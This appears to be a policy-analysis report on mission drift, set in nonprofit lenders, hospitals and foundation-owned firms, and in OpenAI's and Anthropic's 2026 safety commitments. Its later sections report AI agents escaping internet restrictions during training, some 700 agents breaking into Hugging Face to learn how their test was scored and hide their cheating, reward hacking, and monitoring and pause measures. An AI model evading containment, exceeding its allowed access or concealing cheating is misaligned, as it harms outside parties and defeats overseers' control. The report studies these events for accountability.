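A low score is a reason to investigate. But the shelter writes both texts, and if it dismissed half its counselors without editing either text, the score would stay the same. The shelter could also change its wording without changing what it does.

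Spending is better evidence of priorities, but the amount spent on safety can rise while its share of the budget falls. If a developer's budget grows from $100 million to $1 billion while its safety spending grows from $20 million to $100 million, safety's share falls from 20% to 10%. The developer also decides what to count as safety work, and it could reasonably count training that makes a model both safer and easier to sell as either safety or product development.

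Hospitals can also do better on one measure of quality and worse on another. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* compared American hospitals that treated heart attacks. For-profit hospitals had a slightly lower death rate during the first stay (6.26%, against 6.53% at nonprofits), but their patients were more likely to need readmission within thirty days. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, against 54% at nonprofits. Comparisons like these do not show whether any hospital changed. That would require data on the same hospitals over time.

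### Whether small lenders left the poor behind

Microfinance institutions make small loans to people ordinary banks usually ignore. Many began as charities and later became companies. In 1992, for example, the Bolivian nonprofit PRODEM turned its lending business into BancoSol, a bank with shareholders. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, warned that better-off borrowers would crowd out poorer ones.

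Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested for mission drift using data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size, because poorer people usually borrow less. They found no general drift. The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though average income per person in developing countries almost doubled between 1998 and 2008. Rural lending and group lending, which helps people without collateral to borrow, became more common, but fewer lenders gave priority to women.

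Mersland and Strøm also found that lenders with higher profits per borrower made larger loans, as Yunus had feared. Higher costs per borrower had the same effect, and it was about one and a half times as strong. A simplified version of their model shows why. Leaving out deposits and the risk of default, the average loan a lender needs to make is

average loan = (cost per borrower + profit per borrower)/margin per dollar lent

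Suppose a lender earns a margin of 25 cents on each dollar it lends, spends $50 to serve each borrower, and wants a profit of $10 per borrower. Its loans must average $240. If new investors want a profit of $20, the average has to rise to $280. But if the lender also cuts its costs to $40 per borrower, it can meet that demand with loans that still average $240. Commercial pressure can therefore push a lender toward richer customers, but it can also make the lender efficient enough to keep serving poor ones.

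Loan size is an imperfect guide to who the borrowers are. As Mersland and Strøm pointed out, it can rise because existing customers prosper and borrow more, which would be a success for the mission. It can also fall because lenders that specialize in very small loans enter the data late. The lenders they studied had all sought ratings, mostly to attract outside funding. Each supplied only about four years of data, which may be too short a period to reveal slow drift.

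*Mission Drift in Microfinance (2009)* reached a less reassuring conclusion from 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries. Lenders that were commercializing rapidly showed signs of drift: their average loans grew because they were serving different customers. Both results can be true, since a minority of lenders could move to richer customers while others kept the industry average flat by cutting costs or starting to lend in villages.

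A lender can also drift from its mission by keeping its poor customers but charging them more, which a study of loan sizes would not detect. Banco Compartamos, a former charity in Mexico, still made small loans when it sold shares to the public in 2007, but its interest rates were above 80% a year. According to Mersland and Strøm, the sale earned a handful of people $450 million.

Later research has not settled the matter. Cardillo, Cavallo and Torluccio (2026), in *Corporate governance in microfinance institutions*, systematically reviewed 47 studies published between 2005 and 2025 on how governance affects lenders' finances and their service to the poor. They described the findings as fragmented and contradictory.

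### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals offer a more direct test, because hundreds of American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, records what happens to their patients. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, expected new owners to cut whatever patients could not easily see. For example, few people would connect a death eight months after discharge with a test the hospital failed to do, though they would notice a shabby waiting room.

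Picone and colleagues examined 73,503 admissions of older patients to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. During that time, 133 of the hospitals changed from nonprofit or government to for-profit ownership. The table shows how many of their patients died within a year of admission. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from the earliest period, adjusted for differences such as patients' age and illness. One compares each hospital with its own past, and the other compares hospitals within the same local area.

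| Time of admission | Died within a year | Adjusted change, same hospital | Adjusted change, same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more years before conversion | 25% | – | – |
| 3–4 years before | 29% | −0.1 | +3.2 |
| 1–2 years before | 27% | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Year of conversion | 25% | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| 1–2 years after | 39% | +9.2 | +11.7 |
| 3 or more years after | 33% | +0.1 | +5.2 |

Both methods show a large rise in deaths during the first two years after conversion, but their results differ on whether the rise lasted. Hospitals cut staff and wages around the time of conversion and partly reversed the cuts later. Picone and colleagues suggested that new managers first concentrated on profit, then relented when they saw the results. Deaths did not rise at the 81 hospitals that changed in the other direction, which suggests that the disruption of changing owners was not the cause.

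The rise is somewhat uncertain because it rests on few deaths. The reported death rates and margins of error imply only about 200 admissions in the first two years after conversion, so an increase of nine percentage points is about nineteen deaths. In the comparison within the same hospitals, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 17 points, and the increases in deaths within one month and six months were too small to rule out chance.

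Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) found no such rise in a later period. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not (*Becker's Hospital Review*, "Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds"). The study covered the two years before and the two years after each conversion. Converting hospitals became more profitable, but their death rates, quality of care and share of poor patients did not change relative to the others (*The Incidental Economist*, "What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?"). Jha told the *Harvard Gazette* (2014) that for anyone trying to improve hospital care, for-profit or nonprofit status was "a distraction".

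Both studies covered the first two years after conversion, so the length of follow-up doesn't explain their different results. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the earlier finding rests on few deaths. Hospitals may also have had less opportunity to hide poor care by the 2000s. In 2005, Medicare opened a public website comparing hospitals' quality, which made some kinds of neglect easier to see. Joynt's team studied more hospitals and used a matched comparison group, so its result is the better guide to recent conversions. But Joynt limited the claim to quality "in the ways that we could measure", as *Times Republican's From non-profit to for-profit (2016)* reported.

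### Why organizations drift

The economist Burton Weisbrod argued that nonprofits should stay out of businesses unrelated to their missions, mainly because such businesses could cause mission drift. Jones (2007), in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift*, replied that commercial ventures are only one of several causes, and not the most threatening. A charity that gets most of its money from one foundation or government department may change its work to suit that funder. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* also identifies heavy dependence on one provider of resources as a cause.

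Earning money from customers can protect a mission as well as threaten it. *Nonprofit organizations in between the nonprofit and market spheres*, a review of 49 articles, found many reports of harm from business methods, but also that commercial income can make nonprofits more financially stable. By this reasoning, an AI developer with millions of customers could be more independent than one that relies on a single large investor. It would still have to sell what its customers want, and most of them choose a model mainly for what it can do.

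Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, explained drift in terms of accountability. A mixed organization has to answer for both its social and its financial results, and to several groups that want different things. Investors can withhold their money and customers can leave, but the people the organization exists to help may have no way to influence it. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore gave the board an important role in deciding between conflicting aims.

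The risk of mission drift depends on whether an organization's paying customers are also its intended beneficiaries. Wolf and Mair (2019) describe "integrated" organizations, which pursue their social and economic goals through a single activity, and "differentiated" ones, which have a separate activity for each. A microfinance lender is integrated, since lending to poor people is both its business and its mission. It drifts if it looks for richer borrowers. A museum that funds free school visits with its shop's profits is differentiated, and it drifts if it expands the shop and neglects the visits.

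AI developers combine the two forms. Making a model more honest serves both customers and the mission, but work to prevent disasters depends on managers' willingness to fund it with money earned elsewhere. Drift is more likely in that work, and it could happen even while a developer improves the everyday safety of its products.

Hiring also affects whether a mission survives. Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared BancoSol with Los Andes, another Bolivian lender, in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). BancoSol hired both bankers and social workers, and the two groups fell into serious conflict. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them in its own way of lending, which helped it avoid such a split. An AI developer would find this hard to copy, because it needs experienced engineers quickly and many of them come from companies without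 a safety mission.

### Telling drift from adaptation

An organization can also fail its mission by never changing. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio. After a vaccine brought the disease under control, it turned to birth defects in 1958. Few people would call that change a betrayal.

*Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, offers a theory that allows for such cases. It defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image. Outsiders judge whether the organization is still authentic, meaning true to what they think it stands for, and whether it is responsive to changes around it. A new policy can make it look less authentic but more responsive. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, looked authentic but unresponsive because it kept to its familiar business for years while Netflix built a new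 one.

Grimes and colleagues also proposed that both too little and too much money can lead an organization to change its core activities. If it is short of money, it has to do what its funders want. If it has far more than it needs, its leaders can spend the surplus on pet projects. Their example is America Online, whose soaring share price allowed it to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Organizations with about as much money as they need are more likely to change only their peripheral activities. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding. But leading AI developers may face both dangers at once, since they have enormous sums to spend and still depend on investors for their next round of funding.

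The weakness of this approach is that it makes drift depend on what outsiders think. According to Grimes and colleagues, people are more forgiving of a change that leaders have planned and explained, because it looks like a deliberate extension of the organization's identity. Google's expansion into robotics and biotechnology is one of their examples. A safety-focused developer could present weaker safety rules as a natural next step in the same way. Even if everyone believed this explanation, the developer would have moved just as far from its purpose.

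A better test of mission drift is whether the change serves the original purpose under new conditions, and whether the organization gave its reason before it stood to gain from the change. Ebrahim recalls that OpenAI was founded partly to make its findings public and free to use. It has since kept many of them secret. In its 2018 Charter, before it had a product to sell, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. This makes adaptation a more plausible explanation than if OpenAI had first raised these concerns after it had competitors to keep out. Drift is still possible, because secrecy also protects a commercial lead.

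### Companies owned by foundations

The best evidence that a nonprofit can control a large company for generations comes from northern Europe, especially Denmark. Foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. A typical founder gave the foundation a controlling share of the business, and neither the founder nor the family can take it back. The foundation has no owners. It uses its dividends to support the company or pay for things like scientific research.

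Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies owned by foundations kept the same owners for longer than other companies, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market performed at least as well as other listed companies. Foundation ownership may not explain all of this success, since a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a strong business than a failing one.

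These companies do surprisingly well, given that the foundation's directors have little to gain personally from supervising them closely. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen looked for an explanation in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), using data on more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for example by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen interpreted this to mean that directors who do not help run a company can judge it more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

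This finding counts against arrangements like OpenAI's, in which almost the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, not safety. A distant foundation might be good at noticing that managers are wasting money without knowing whether their product is dangerous. Its directors would need their own technical advice and a reason to care about something other than the company's value.

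Foundations can also be impatient owners. In 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation that controls it wanted faster change than the company's board did. The company's chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chairman of the company. Under competitive pressure, the foundation used its power over the company's directors to speed the company up, and the two boards became less separate.

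The Danish companies also show that a foundation can keep control without owning most of the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but about 77% of the votes. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own more than half of the brewer's shares. The foundation then changed the charter so that it could keep a majority of the votes with as little as a quarter of the shares, which allowed Carlsberg to raise money for a large takeover.

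Ebrahim argues that OpenAI's foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control when it accepted a 26% stake in the company. The comparison with Novo Nordisk suggests this overstates the loss, because OpenAI's foundation still appoints all of the company's directors. Ebrahim prefers other models. When the California health insurer Health Net became for-profit in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation. The *Philadelphia Inquirer*, which is wholly owned by a nonprofit institute, has been a public benefit corporation since 2016, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. A larger stake would give OpenAI's foundation more money for its charitable work but would not necessarily make it more cautious, since nearly all of its estimated $130 billion endowment consists of shares in the company it is supposed to restrain.

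### How much applies to AI developers

The pressures that researchers have found in lenders and hospitals are likely to be stronger at an AI developer, because it needs much more capital. The average loan in Mersland and Strøm's data was less than $750, while SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a single $41 billion investment in OpenAI in late 2025. A Danish brewer whose foundation refuses to sell shares may grow slowly for a decade and remain a good brewer, but a developer that cannot pay for enough chips falls behind the frontier. If its leaders believe that staying at the frontier is part of the mission, they would have both a commercial and a moral reason to accept investors' terms.

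The mechanisms of drift should still apply to developers, because they depend on a few large funders, answer to people who can withdraw their money, and hire thousands of newcomers. The research on lenders also suggests that organizations can resist drift by making their mission cheaper to pursue. If automated tests cut the cost and time of checking a model, a developer could satisfy impatient investors without checking less. It would have to spend the savings on safety, as the efficient lenders used theirs to keep making small loans.

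Hospitals are a poor guide to whether frontier AI developers could correct their mistakes. If Picone and colleagues were right, hospital managers cut staffing too far, saw more patients die and reversed some of the cuts within a few years. The harm was serious, but it was limited to particular hospitals and left records that the managers could learn from. The worst accidents with frontier AI might be much larger and leave no chance to correct the mistake.

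Drift toward such an accident would also be hard to detect from results. Suppose weaker precautions raise the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 each year. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely under the old precautions and still 90% likely under the new ones:

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99 and (1 − 1/100)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A clean record would therefore say almost nothing about whether the danger had grown tenfold, so researchers have to examine the developer's precautions directly.

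## OpenAI's safety commitments under pressure

By late 2026, OpenAI had published many safety commitments and had failed to keep several of them when computing power, time or information ran short. This may be because the same managers oversee its safety work and its frontier AI development, or simply because it grew very fast. Separating safety work from development would help only if the first explanation is right.

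### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, while the company kept buying more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units and gave the team 5 units a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 5% to 0.6% by the fourth year.

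The team apparently received less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever's vote to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier may also have contributed to the team's end.

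OpenAI later closed two more groups. Its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and gave the members other jobs. Neither closure proves that OpenAI did less safety work, since researchers can continue the same work elsewhere in the company, but Leike's complaint is stronger evidence of a reduction because it concerned resources.

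Any AI company with too few chips would be tempted to favor the products that pay for them, but OpenAI's safety researchers depended on the same supply of chips as ChatGPT. This fits the model in which capability work makes safety work more expensive. A separate institute would not have had to compete with ChatGPT for chips inside the company, though it might never have been able to afford as many.

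By August 2026, OpenAI was putting substantial resources into a different kind of safety work. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new system for monitoring models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also gave safety research priority when it moved work to more secure systems, but it made these changes only after its models had attacked another company.

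### The promise to halt development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main statement of when it would slow down. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out the stricter safeguards for "Critical" models, so it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

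OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. They may also relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is reasonable if strict rules at one company would no longer prevent much harm, but it also lets one careless developer lower standards at another, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

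On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticized OpenAI's restructuring from the start, called the framework "watered-down". The table compares the framework with the older rules.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
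|---|---|---|
| Legal status | OpenAI's own policy | California can penalize violations |
| Size of disaster | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical and cyber threats, and AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological threats, manipulation and loss of control |
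| Models | Includes major systems used only inside OpenAI | Mostly models released to the public |
| Most dangerous level of cyber ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is too high |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a model warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their advice |

Calling the newer framework "watered-down" is only partly fair. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger than the Preparedness Framework. One of these is manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so OpenAI has now made a commitment under the law that it had stopped making voluntarily. But the two documents describe the most dangerous level of cyber ability in almost the same words, and only the Preparedness Framework, which carries no legal penalties, requires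 a halt.

OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes further than the law requires. Lawyers at almost any company would advise against promising a regulator more than the law requires, so the difference is weak evidence about OpenAI's dual role. Because of it, however, California cannot enforce OpenAI's strongest promise in the same way as the weaker ones.

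OpenAI had to act on that promise on August 7, 2026, when it decided a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber ability. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, but much of that work stayed paused.

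The framework seems to require a full halt, but OpenAI continued some training while it was still developing parts of its approach to safeguards. OpenAI could reply that its evidence about Astra was preliminary and that it had already set stricter security rules for the work it allowed. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted its largest run on August 28, before updating the framework. The coalition objected that OpenAI was improvising protections it should have specified in advance. The AEC made a similar choice in 1971, when it issued interim rules on emergency cooling before its own experts had finished their work.

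### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little human direction) got around a restriction on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

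OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behavior by its agents on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The pause ended on October 1.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also states in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also said frontier training now ran without live internet access.

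OpenAI stopped work on its best models for days, which was expensive, even though the agent had reached only a chatbot. But by then several states were investigating the company and lawmakers were calling for slower development, so a developer with no interest in safety might also have paused to limit its legal risk.

A smaller pause is better evidence of voluntary caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. The company created new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It published the report on July 20, a day before it disclosed the far more serious failure at Hugging Face.

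### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The table lists the main warnings and decisions, based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Not For Private Gain's account, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

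| Date | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not make the leaders of the July response aware of the message board's importance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a test | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
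| July 4 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Repaired the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents regained access to the internet | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak | Did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
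| July 19 | A security alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Investigators linked OpenAI's agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face, and informed the public on July 21 |

The attack came about seven weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after OpenAI staff decided not to stop the test. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

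Commercial pressure is not an obvious explanation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so stopping the test would not have delayed its launch. OpenAI ran the test partly for safety, to find out what its models could do and what protections they would need. It deliberately used fewer safeguards than in its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such attacks more than a hundred times less likely.

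Poor communication explains more of the failure. The response to the crash in July did not draw on what one team had seen in May. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island were not prepared for a stuck valve, even though one had stuck at an Ohio reactor in 1977. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Meta did not start as an AI safety organization, so the dual role cannot be the only reason developers failed to contain their models.

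OpenAI's staff had to judge a test that their own employer wanted to complete. An outside safety body would have faced the same technical problems but had less reason to keep OpenAI's research on schedule. This matters even if everyone acted honestly, because people tend to interpret ambiguous warnings in ways that let them continue.

The monitoring decision also involved a trade-off over resources. OpenAI already had a system that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had concentrated it on work it considered riskier. The company later calculated that an improved version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had adjusted the monitor to recognize behavior seen in the incident.

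### OpenAI's investigation and reforms

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, five weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack, and the findings were often unflattering. Some training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environments, which may have taught them to do it again. OpenAI also wrote that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The Atomic Energy Commission had kept its 1965 accident study from the public for eight years, but OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret because Hugging Face had already announced it.

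OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior, and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. In their own 91-page report, METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored so that they could hide their cheating. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they could already produce them. METR said that OpenAI had set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations.

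But OpenAI limited the outside review to July 7–13. That period included most of the attack but not the May sighting or the June 27 decision to let the test continue. Outsiders could therefore check OpenAI's account of what its agents did much better than its account of why people failed to stop them.

The most promising reform is that staff are expected to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, OpenAI's responders let the test continue because they did not think stopping it was necessary. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Such rules reduce the conflict of interest without moving the decision outside the company, provided managers accept that false alarms will interrupt work.

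### Three dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" because they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

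Without seeing the messages, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Other companies also dismiss people for mishandling confidential information, and an AI developer has good reasons to protect details that could help attackers. But OpenAI writes its confidentiality rules, decides whether staff have broken them, and has a commercial interest in what an outside evaluator learns. The AEC's treatment of Gofman and Tamplin raised the same problem. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining researchers may now share less with evaluators than the company would like.

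### Changes to the mission statement

In *Fortune*, Gioino compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and wrote that every one before the latest had contained the word "safely". But the statements quoted in the article include that word only for 2022 and 2023. Earlier ones used "safe AI" instead.

Two other changes to OpenAI's stated mission are more informative. Until 2020, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI. From 2021, its stated mission was to build general-purpose AI itself. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI also dropped its original claim that it had no need to generate a financial return. It had set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, years before it changed the wording.

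OpenAI said that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. Ebrahim was concerned that directors would be harder to hold accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. The rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues partly addresses this concern. The restructuring agreements also require the company to adopt OpenAI's Charter. Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to AGI, and how it would provide that help.

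### Advice to lawmakers

In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a national framework based on state safety laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI had published its rules for complying with California's law only days earlier, so it was recommending standards it had already prepared to meet.

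Less than two weeks before the blueprint appeared, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. There is no evidence that anyone who wrote the blueprint knew. Policy staff at any large company may not know what its engineers have just discovered, but this matters more when lawmakers rely on the company for information.

OpenAI has also promised to support international rules on when AI development should slow or stop, even if that delays its own models. Such rules could benefit both the public and the company, since a developer loses less by slowing down if its competitors must do the same.

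### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how closely it monitored them, and broke its own policies. Bonta attributes the Hugging Face attack to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

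According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by supplying mostly public information and redacted messages. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and a company may have good reasons to finish investigating before it publishes details. But if the numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents.

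In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, the independent review and the company's stronger safeguards. The company said it took the problem seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

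Similar incidents at other developers support OpenAI's claim that the technical problem is not unique to it, but they do not refute the allegation that its public assurances were false. Any company may exaggerate the safety of its products, but one founded with a commitment to safety has more reason to assure the public that its products are safe, and the public has stronger grounds for believing it.

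Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders would probably matter more than these penalties. A ruling that OpenAI deceived the public by ignoring its own policies could also give voluntary safety promises some legal force. Developers would then have more reason to keep their promises, though they might make fewer.

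## Anthropic's safety commitments under pressure

OpenAI promised to halt work on its most dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards, but then halted only part of that work. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2026, before its models reached the levels where it expected the safeguards to be hardest to put in place. In the following months it fought the US government over limits on military use of its models, kept a powerful model from general release and delayed training its next one.

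### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first safety framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy as a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for preventing catastrophes, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths.

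Under the original policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger defenses against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever the company's protections fell behind.

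| Version | Date | When Anthropic would stop or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Whenever protections fell behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Whenever protections were inadequate, unless a rival had passed or was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
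| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic made clear that it could also choose to pause in other cases |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, with a new definition of the ability that triggers the promised delays |

Even before 2026, Anthropic sometimes changed rules it found hard to follow. In its 2024 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline and running other tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is reasonable, and the company disclosed the lapses itself.

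In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 protections into use, Anthropic stopped requiring them to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. That timing is a reason to be more suspicious of the change. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

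### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In a report, the research organization RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

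In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include stronger security and a convincing argument that each powerful model is safe, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

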